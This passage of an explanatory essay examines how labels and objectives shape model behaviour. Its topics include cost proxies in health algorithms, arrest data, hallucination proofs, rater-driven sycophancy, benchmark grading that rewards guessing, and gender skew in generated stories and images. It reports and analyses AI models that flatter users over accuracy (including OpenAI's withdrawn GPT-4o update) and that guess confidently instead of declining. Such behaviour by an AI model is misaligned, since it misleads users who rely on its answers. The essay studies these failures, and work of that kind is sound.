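| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
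| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This is strong evidence that the label caused the difference, because the patients, inputs and training method stayed the same. The paper's summary gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that figure comes from a simulation. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The larger change therefore shows how far the original scores were from that standard, not the effect of changing the label.

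The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758. Doctors at the hospital had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

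The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. The hospital presumably wants to find the patients the programme would help most, and they may not be the sickest.

A buyer who tested the original algorithm on new patients' costs would have found it accurate for both groups. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. A buyer with health records could have found the racial gap without knowing the label, but would have had to guess at its cause.

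### Arrests and convictions in place of crime

Courts and police forces have a harder version of this problem, because they have no equivalent of a blood test for whether someone committed an offence. Write x for what a model receives about a person. If the label is an arrest, the model estimates

P(arrest | x) = P(offence | x) · P(arrest | offence, x) + P(no offence | x) · P(arrest | no offence, x)

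Suppose 10% of adults in each of two districts commit a drug offence in a given year. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 30% of the offenders there, but only 10% of those in the second. If they arrest nobody by mistake, 3% of adults in the first district and 1% in the second have an arrest on record. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will assign people in the first district three times the risk of those in the second, although both groups offend at the same rate.

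The records in this example cover every adult, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. A held-out test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the test labels are also arrests. If the police sent more patrols to the district with the higher scores, next year's records would make the difference look even larger.

Obermeyer and colleagues compare their own case to policing, where recorded crime partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups. They make a similar point about hiring models that predict supervisors' ratings, which may contain the supervisors' prejudices.

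Using convictions as labels removes some mistaken arrests but adds the decisions of prosecutors, judges and juries. Wu and Zhang's labels had this weakness. How much it matters probably depends on the offence, since police learn of most homicides, for example, but only a small share of drug use.

A score of 3% may still be a correct estimate of the chance of arrest. It becomes misleading when a judge reads it as the chance that the person will commit a crime.

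### Text prediction and what people often write

A language model's first objective, predicting text, also differs from what most users want. Suppose a corpus contains the same question many times, followed by a popular wrong answer in 70% of cases and the right answer in 30%. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. Its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 · log q − 0.3 · log(1 − q)

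which is smallest at q = 0.7. The best possible predictor of this text therefore gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. (Real passages offer more clues, so a model may learn that the myth is common on gossip sites and rare in encyclopaedias.) Post-training can change such tendencies, including which gender a model assigns to an unnamed nurse.

A language model can produce plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, even if its training corpus contains no false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that good predictors of text should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

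"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example, since they follow no pattern that a model could learn. A corpus may give Einstein's birthday thousands of times and another person's only once, perhaps in an obituary. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of birthdays that appear once to estimate how many never appear. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

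The proof uses an easier task, sorting statements into true and false when half of them are true. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model generates falsehoods at a rate at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task, minus some correction terms. One correction is small only if the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration, because if it were miscalibrated, adjusting its probabilities would reduce the loss.

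These errors result from the objective, and not every program has to make them. A database with a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions and return "I don't know" for everything else. It would make no false statements, but it would predict text very poorly.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked an open language model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

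Common associations may also override what a user has just written. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, since people usually walk short distances, although the car has to get there too. On 500 similar trick questions about everyday situations, written by the researchers, Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

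A second test described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. When models had to reply with only a name, between 2.5% and 37.2% of answers named the wrong person across eight model set-ups. Models often made this mistake even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. This is good evidence that missing knowledge does not explain all the errors. The evidence linking the errors to how often the associations occur in training text is weaker, because it comes from a mathematical model of the process and not from counts in a corpus.

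### Human approval and agreeable answers

The model that stands in for human raters in post-training usually learns from their choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, commonly with the formula

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A agrees, and answer B politely corrects the user. If raters prefer A 55% of the time, the formula makes A's score higher than B's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Despite this small difference, a model trained only to maximise the score would give answer A every time, whereas one trained to predict text would have reproduced the 55–45 split. In practice, developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which reduces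 this effect.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Raters seem to encourage it. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters in an existing dataset of comparisons were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, released in 2025 and published in Science in 2026, measured how common sycophancy is. They compared how eleven language models and people responded to requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often, so if people had endorsed 40 of 100 users, the models would have endorsed about 60. Some of the human judgements came from a Reddit forum where strangers judge each other's quarrels, and they may be harsher than a friend or counsellor. Participants in the team's experiments also rated the sycophantic answers as better,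 so a developer who trained a model on ratings like theirs would reward sycophancy.

Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of approval from the effect of the corpus, which also contains plenty of polite agreement. An episode at OpenAI comes closer to doing so. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update included other changes, so this was not a clean experiment, but OpenAI knew what it had changed in the objective and could compare the model before and after. A user who noticed only the flattery would not have known its cause.

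### When guessing pays

Developers also train and test language models on questions with an answer key. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of grading such questions causes hallucinations to persist after post-training.

Suppose a right answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer scores p points on average. Guessing therefore has a higher average score than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365.

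Now suppose that a wrong answer loses k points. The average score for answering becomes

p · 1 − (1 − p) · k

This is above zero when p(1 + k) > k, or p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence t, set k = t/(1 − t). Then 1 + k = 1/(1 − t), so k/(1 + k) = t, as required. A threshold of 50% calls for a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 75% for 3 points, and a threshold of 90% for 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

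Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model outputs "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 4 right. If each correct answer earns 1 point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the guessing model scores 64 and the other scores 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guessing model's 36 wrong answers lower its score by 108 points to −44, while the other model still scores 60.

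Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. The researchers recommend adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating in each question the confidence threshold for answering, so that a model can adjust to it. Anyone could then check whether the model answers fewer questions, and gets a larger share of them right, as the threshold rises.

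The derivation is correct, but the step from benchmarks to trained models is less certain, because the list of benchmarks doesn't show what reward any company used in training. Kalai and colleagues assume that developers shape their models to do well on prominent tests, which is plausible given how much attention the rankings get. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, also argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question and labs to train them that way.

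Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to adjust a model, the probabilities it gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards they matched less well. Both versions had the same pretraining corpus, so something in post-training must have caused the change, though not necessarily the grading of answers.

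### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. "Guessing rate" is a fair name for this, although a model may also be very confident in a wrong answer.

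The rates differ widely. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, so the conditions were not quite equal.

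A guessing rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A model that got 99 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, was at one point in first place on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a rate of 1%. A model can achieve that by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, however little it knows.

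Accuracy and the guessing rate together show how much the choice of penalty for wrong answers matters. The published scores for the two Gemini models fit a rule that adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under the same rule, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 48 with a guessing rate of 50%, would have answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The first and last score columns below are calculated from these figures.

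| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Score with no penalty | Published score (penalty 1) | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | 48 | 46 | about 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | 58 | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 65 | 48 | about −91 |

Each of the three models comes first under one of the rules. The last column is a little unfair to Claude Opus 5.5, which might have declined more questions if it had been told about the nine-point penalty for each mistake. But a user who can't check the answers, and who would suffer serious harm from a mistake, has good reason to prefer Gemini 4 Argon even though it is less knowledgeable.

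The figures also depend heavily on the test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the same model that month. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis cannot have been measuring the same thing, and a buyer's impression of the model would be very different depending on whose figures they saw.

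The rates alone don't show that Google penalised wrong answers in training while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The companies' models also differ in their corpora, their size and the example answers used in post-training. A model may guess because training rewarded guessing, or because it cannot distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones, in which case even a heavy penalty might not stop the guessing.

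Comparing successive models from one company helps only a little, because the models may differ in many ways besides their objective. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy, so a developer can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. To isolate the effect of the objective, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model on the same questions, penalizing wrong answers in only one, and compare how often each declines to answer. Obermeyer and colleagues used a similar approach when they changed only the label.

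## Whether language models follow the world or their training text

Outsiders can seldom retrain a language model to see how its training shaped an output, but for a few models they can search the whole training corpus. They can then compare the model's output with how often the corpus contains the same association and with a record of the world from outside the corpus.

### Three measurements and what they show

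If a model writes short stories about chefs, a researcher can count how many of the fictional chefs are women, how often its training corpus refers to chefs as women, and how many working chefs are women according to labour statistics. The figures in this table are invented.

| Women among chefs in the corpus | In labour statistics | In the model's stories | Most natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
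| 25% | 25% | 25% | The stories could follow either one |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | The stories follow the corpus |
| 10% | 25% | 25% | Something besides the overall count, such as post-training, brought the stories closer to the world |
| 10% | 25% | 60% | Neither figure explains the stories, or one of the measurements is wrong |

Even close agreement in the first row can't show whether a model follows the world or its training text. Such agreement is common because people often describe the world as it is. The informative cases are those where the corpus and the world differ. Even then, a match between output and corpus is only a correlation, and proving that the text caused the output would take retraining the model.

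Most companies keep their corpora private, so outsiders can measure only the model and the world. In the second row, they would find too few women in the stories but could not tell whether the corpus or post-training was responsible. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, wanted to know how often the names of Arab places and dishes occur in the training text of several well-known models, but had to use a public collection of web pages as a stand-in.

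OLMo, a family of language models from the research institute Ai2, is an exception. Ai2 publishes the corpora, the post-training data and copies of the models saved between training stages. It argues that people who adapt a model need to know which training choices changed its behaviour, and that an open system lets them find out by experiment instead of guessing. (Openness also makes it possible to build tools that trace a single output to particular documents.)

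Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made all three measurements for 220 occupations. They searched the training corpus of an early OLMo model for sentences containing both an occupation and a gendered word, and counted gendered words in texts the model wrote about the same occupations. Women were scarcer in the corpus than in US labour statistics, and only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Before post-training, the model's output correlated strongly with the corpus but had a slightly lower share of women. This result is close to the second row of the table. Post-training raised the share of women, but the stereotyped differences between occupations remained.

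### Fame and frequency in 7.4 trillion tokens

Fame allows the same comparison, because it can be measured for almost any name in both a corpus and an outside record. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) searched the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) on which Ai2 trained two OLMo models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion.

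They drew at random 5,000 each of people, places, organisations, works of art and products from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They counted how often each name and its unambiguous aliases appeared in the corpus, then kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common of each type, 2,000 in all. As an outside record, they used the number of views each one's Wikipedia page received from July 2015 to the end of 2024.

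They asked the models to score each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000 three times and averaged the scores. They also asked which of two names was more popular, for every pair within a type, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the answers into a ranking. The same formula is used in post-training to convert raters' choices into scores.

The published results are correlations between each ranking and the ranking by corpus frequency, averaged over the five types.

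| Correlation with corpus frequency | All names | Rarest 200 per type | Most common 200 per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | .76 | .10 | .41 |
| 7-billion model, scores | .61 | .24 | .30 |
| 7-billion model, comparisons | .74 | .28 | .45 |
| 32-billion model, scores | .75 | .24 | .36 |
| 32-billion model, comparisons | .80 | .31 | .51 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments agree more closely with the corpus than with Wikipedia pageviews. That conclusion requires the correlation between the judgments and the pageviews, which the table omits. The table does show that the larger model's comparisons are closer to the corpus than pageviews are. But the comparisons could still be closer to pageviews than to the corpus, just as Bristol is closer to London than Cardiff is, yet much closer to Cardiff than to London.

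The published figures do put limits on the missing one. If the model's ranking has correlation a with the corpus, and the pageviews have correlation b with it, then the correlation between the model and the pageviews must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For people, a = .837 for the larger model's comparisons and b = .820 for the pageviews, so the missing correlation could lie anywhere between about .37 and almost 1. At the lower end, the model would follow the corpus far more closely than it follows the pageviews, and at the upper end the reverse would be true.

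The correlations for all names are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers kept only the most common and the rarest names. A ranking that put every common name above every rare one, but ordered the names at random within each half, would have a correlation of .75 with corpus frequency. Most of the values in the first column are close to that, so they show little more than that the models can tell common names from rare ones.

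The rare names provide better evidence. Among the 200 rarest places, corpus frequency has almost no correlation with pageviews (−.02) but a correlation of .24 with the larger model's comparisons, so pageviews cannot explain the model's agreement with the corpus. That agreement is weak, though, and some kind of fame that pageviews miss might have raised both a place's number of mentions and its position in the model's ranking.

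Mozafari and colleagues take the near-zero figures as a sign that pageviews are unreliable for obscure names. The corpus counts could equally be unreliable, since neither measures fame directly. The study supports the modest claim that the rankings reflect corpus frequency to some extent, beyond what pageviews account for. It is still unclear whether the rankings follow the corpus more than the world, but the team has released its data, so anyone can calculate the missing correlation.

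### An experiment with known errors

Researchers who train small models can change the training text without changing the facts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems with answers, half of which were correct and half wrong. When all the wrong answers followed one consistent false rule, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This rose to 90% when the wrong answers came from ten different false rules.

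The proportion of correct answers in the text was the same both times. With ten rules, the false answers together received about 61% of the probability, so the models had not become better at favouring the truth overall. The correct answer was more probable than each false answer individually because the false answers split the rest of the text between them. In a larger model, still tiny by commercial standards, with errors made at random, correct answers received 59% of the probability, somewhat more than their share of the text.

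If this carries over to large models, they will tend to answer correctly where people make scattered mistakes and incorrectly where many people repeat the same mistake. Counting true and false statements would not distinguish these cases.

### Female characters in OLMo 3

Post-training complicates the comparison further. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examines the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at four stages of training. The base model had learned only to predict text. Ai2 then trained it on example answers, next on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards from automatic checks.

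At each stage, the researchers had the model write about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. They varied the person's education and the randomness of the model's word choice, and collected 9,600 narratives in total. A second language model classified each character as male, female or unstated. It was right 90.5% of the time on separate narratives whose prompts had specified the gender.

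They report the change as an odds ratio. The odds of a female character are the chance that the character is female divided by the chance that the character is male, so equal chances give odds of 1. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean for an occupation in which half of the base model's characters were women.

| After training on | Odds compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval | Share of women, starting from 50% |
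|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Pairs of answers | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Automatic checks | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Occupation still mattered far more than training stage. The odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

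Gadhia and colleagues then searched the example answers for an explanation. The dataset of about 2.1 million exchanges contains 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones, a surplus of 7.7%, or odds of 1.08. Most of the 15 occupations, however, appear more often with men than with women. A forecast based on the overall word count would have predicted almost no change, and one based on the occupations would have predicted a shift towards men.

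Some of the first jump may come from a difference in prompts. The base model cannot follow instructions, so it had to continue the opening of a narrative, while the later versions were asked to write one. The three later versions shared a prompt, but their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the steady climb from 2.31 to 3.14 is less certain than the rise above the base model.

The count also covered only the first post-training dataset, leaving out the pairs of answers, the automatic checks and the original corpus. Even before post-training, the base model produced more women than labour statistics would suggest for nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers considered. The early OLMo model that Thaler and colleagues studied had the opposite skew before post-training. The two models learned from different corpora, but Gadhia and colleagues' prompt also mentioned gender as one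 of the details to fill in, and the earlier study's prompts did not.

### Why word counts do not predict the output

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) may bring out habits the model has already learned. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 example answers and identified several habits that became stronger, such as telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. When they removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit and repeated the training, the effect was usually no greater than that of removing 10% at random.

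Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet filtering them out did not make the phrase rarer. Training on coding problems alone produced several other habits, including politically liberal answers. Refusing harmful requests was the clear exception, since removing the relevant examples did reduce it.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already picked up an assistant's manner, and that almost any set of helpful answers would bring it out. Stories with female characters may be part of that manner. Their experiment used a shortened form of fine-tuning and did not test gender, so this explanation of OLMo 3's behavior remains a guess. Rewards are another possible explanation, since they can amplify a slight preference among raters without adding any female words to the text.

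Word counts can also mislead because the same word can have several uses. Naous and Xu found that models recognised moderately common Arab places, names and dishes better than some that appeared more than a million times in the web text. Many of the very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube", for instance, is both a dish and an adjective meaning "flipped", so a high count doesn't mean that the text often mentions the dish.

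A model can falsely appear to contradict its training text when researchers count one thing in the text and test another in the model. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined a model that fills in missing words in hospital notes. Of 32 statistically significant differences between groups of patients, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in its training notes. Soetan concludes that the model produced most of this bias itself.

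But the count sorted notes by the race in each patient's admission record, while the test changed the words for race and sex within a sentence. A note about a Black patient may never mention race, in which case the model could not have learned from it to connect "refused" with "Black". The model had also trained on general text before any hospital notes, and Soetan did not count that text.

More specific counts can match a model's outputs better. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) built simple predictors from OLMo 2's training text, including one that counts which words share a sentence, and compared them with a small OLMo 2 model's choice of tense for different years. The model's mismatch score against the shared-sentence predictor was 0.61, while a random baseline scored about 1.03. After the second stage of training, the model's advantage over the baseline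 was half as large.

### Opposite skews against the same statistics

Most studies of gender in AI outputs have no access to a corpus and compare the outputs only with labour statistics. Their results are mixed.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten language models write 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. All ten produced fewer men than US labour statistics imply. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only five. Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training is the cause, partly because an older model without it, GPT-2 XL, made 82% of its protagonists men. GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways, so the OLMo 3 study is better evidence about the cause.

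Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by each model's share of men. Every model's ranking was closer to people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than to the labour statistics. A model can therefore get the share of women wrong in most occupations and still rank them in an order people find familiar.

A language model can also misrepresent how much people vary. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, collected more than 1.5 million fictional profiles from four language models, covering 41 occupations. For the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of profiles the same gender. The most common gender is a sensible guess for a single profile, but repeating that guess across a thousand profiles leaves out the minority entirely.

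The gender a model gave most workers in an occupation was not always the real majority. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Across occupations, women were somewhat over-represented on average, but a curve fitted to all four models together puts them 6.1 percentage points too low in an occupation where they are about 36% of workers. Curves fitted to each model separately put them 7 to 11 points too high for three of the models and 8 points too low for Gemini 2.5. An average error describes very few occupations accurately when a model pushes most of them close to 0% or 100% women.

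In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. On average, the share of women was 20 to 31 percentage points lower than in labour statistics, depending on the version. In the worst case, 22% of the social workers pictured were women, compared with 82% in the workforce.

Stories and images can show opposite gender biases even when the models come from the same company. In Chen and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the models that overrepresented women in their stories. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT Image 1 drew men 88% of the time for jobs that men and women hold in roughly equal numbers.

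### How the task, the language and the baseline change the verdict

A language model can give different results for the same role depending on whether it is asked who usually fills that role or asked to create media about someone in it. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same question to eight language models and also asked the models for scripts and other media featuring someone in that role.

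The answers to direct questions followed the local surveys fairly closely, with an average correlation of .81 for the five general-purpose models. The scripts had far more men than the direct answers. For cooks, the share of men was roughly 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the scripts.

The shift towards men also varied with the language of the prompt. In English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria, it was small and not statistically significant. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but Hausa showed no such increase. A company that tested only in English could miss a skew that affects its customers who use Hindi.

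Kazemi and colleagues point out that about three in four film and television characters are also male, and suggest that the models learned the pattern from such material. That is plausible, but they did not have the models' training data to check this. The only model that shifted towards women fits their explanation, because it had received extra training on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, but its shift was only borderline statistically significant.

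These scripts skewed male, while Chen and colleagues' stories skewed female. The prompts in the newer study named a nationality and included household tasks, and the two teams identified gender differently, one mainly from names and the other from the whole text. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so it isn't safe to generalise that language models write too many women, or too few.

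The outside record needs checking too. Gupta and Brown had to decide which official category matched the word "cleaner". Women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, so they used a weighted average of 46%. Their image models showed women as 8% to 20% of cleaners. That is below all three figures, but the gap ranges from 9 to 81 percentage points depending on the model and the category.

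In India, Kazemi and colleagues' survey agreed well with official statistics for formal jobs but poorly overall. They attribute the poor overall agreement to labour surveys that undercount women in informal work. A model that matched such statistics would reproduce a selection effect in the record.

A researcher may also compare outputs with an equal split instead of the makeup of the workforce. Contreras, who works for the company whose software ran the evaluation, reports both comparisons for 13 image models. The results for three of these models show how much the choice of comparison matters.

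| Share of men | Male-dominated jobs | Mixed jobs | Female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 38% |
| Google Imagen 4 Fast | 88% | 60% | 24% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% |

Of the three models, Nova Canvas is closest to an equal split between men and women and furthest from the workforce. Imagen 4 Fast is closest to the workforce. Gen-4 reached a nearly even overall share, 47% men, by exaggerating the division between men's and women's jobs more than any other model in the study. Each percentage comes from about 25 images, so small differences between percentages are unreliable.

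Across all 13 models, the clear exaggeration was in male-dominated jobs, where 93% of the images showed men. In female-dominated jobs the figure was 22.5%, slightly more men than in the workforce. (The paper's text describes this as too few men, which contradicts its own averages.)

### Whether a model should match the statistics

A gap between a model's outputs and labour statistics does not show whether the model should change. Van der Linden and colleagues call the statistics a descriptive baseline, not an ideal, and Gadhia and colleagues also say they do not consider the statistics a target.

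Whether a model's output should match real-world proportions depends on what the output is for. A company that generates a thousand imaginary chefs to test a design for kitchen equipment needs roughly the real mixture of people, or the equipment may not suit the chefs who use it. An illustrator of children's books doesn't need to match the real proportions. About 8% of US firefighters are women, and a book with three firefighters cannot reproduce that percentage. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less likely to consider a career attainable if they see no one like themselves in it, which is a reason to depart from the statistics.

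There is also a case for staying close to the real proportions, because readers may take generated people as information about the world. Showing equal numbers of men and women in a profession with few women can hide the fact that women have trouble entering it. A direct question about the share of women among firefighters has a correct answer, whatever an illustrator prefers. A model could give that answer and still draw as many women as men without contradicting itself.

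The conflict is sharper for pay. The models in Van der Linden and colleagues' study also gave each fictional worker a salary. In the 25 occupations with usable official figures, men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the four models produced a typical gap of zero. That is wrong as a description of American pay, but reproducing the gap in advice on what to offer a new employee would be discriminatory. Hiring recommendations raise a further difficulty because labour statistics record who holds a job, not who would do it well.

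Kazemi and colleagues argue that choosing the target is a value judgment to be made by policymakers, the organisations that use a model and the people affected. Even when users have chosen a target, asking the model to meet it may not work. When GPT-5.1 was told to balance the genders, the correlation between its scripts and the local surveys fell from .45 to −.22, because it put women in many roles that respondents associated with men. Telling the models to match the real people who do each job brought no reliable improvement in any of the eight tested.

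## What fresh test data can establish about an undocumented model

Measuring how often a model is wrong takes much less access than tracing its outputs to its training data, which requires access that few people have. A hospital can measure the error rate of a program that reads X-rays by picking several hundred of its own patients at random, having specialists establish the right answers, and counting the program's mistakes. The count is equally good evidence whether or not the developer published the training images.

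Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, point out that a model may perform badly even if its developer used flawless data and ran the training exactly as promised. So a user who only wants to know how often a model errs on average can find out by testing it on fresh data, but not from an account of its training.

### How many cases a test needs

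Draw n cases at random from the target population and give each a loss between 0 and 1. As before, R is the average loss over the whole population, and R̂ is the average in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To prove the bound, let Z be the loss on one case minus R, so that Z is zero on average and its values span a range of 1. Hoeffding showed that for any such quantity and any positive s, the average of e^(sZ) is at most e^(s²/8). Because the draws are independent, the average of e^(s × sum) over n draws is at most e^(ns²/8). If the sample average is too high by at least ε, the sum is at least nε, and e^(s × sum) is at least e^(snε). A positive quantity with average A reaches B with probability at most A/B, so the probability of such a sample is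 at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). Setting s = 4ε minimizes this limit, giving e^(−2nε²). The factor of 2 covers samples whose average is too low.

To be wrong with a probability of at most δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

| Margin either way | Confidence | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 95% | 185 |
| 5 points | 95% | 738 |
| 5 points | 99.9% | 1,521 |
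| 1 point | 95% | 18,445 |

If a model gets 12% of 738 random cases wrong, its true error rate is between 7% and 17%, with 95% confidence. Extra confidence is cheap and extra precision is expensive, because halving the margin takes four times as many cases. (Pollsters' usual formula gives 385 cases for five points, but it relies on an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly for any sample size.)

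The number of test cases required does not depend on the model or the size of the population. A rule with two parameters and a network with a trillion both need 738 cases, whether the population is a town or a continent. The number of examples needed for training, by contrast, can grow without limit as the family of possible rules becomes richer.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on how the tester chose and labelled the cases, and on what happens to the model and the population afterwards.

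| Condition | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| The tester draws cases at random from the target population | The vendor supplies the test cases |
| The draws are independent | Ten X-rays of one patient count as ten cases |
| The labels are correct and record what the user cares about | The labels give patients' costs, but the user wants their needs |
| Every sampled case gets a label | A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
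| The loss has a known upper limit | A single error could cost more than all the others together |
| Nobody adjusts the model to the test cases or changes it later | The provider updates the model a week after the test |
| The population stays the same | A new disease changes what patients' X-rays look like |
| The sample is large enough for every comparison the tester makes | A buyer tests 20 models and relies on the best score |

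Replacing 2/δ with 2k/δ solves the last problem, because the margin then holds for all k models at once. For 20 models and a margin of five points, this raises the number of cases needed from 738 to 1,337. A loss with a larger range also needs only a larger sample, as long as the tester knows the limit of that range.

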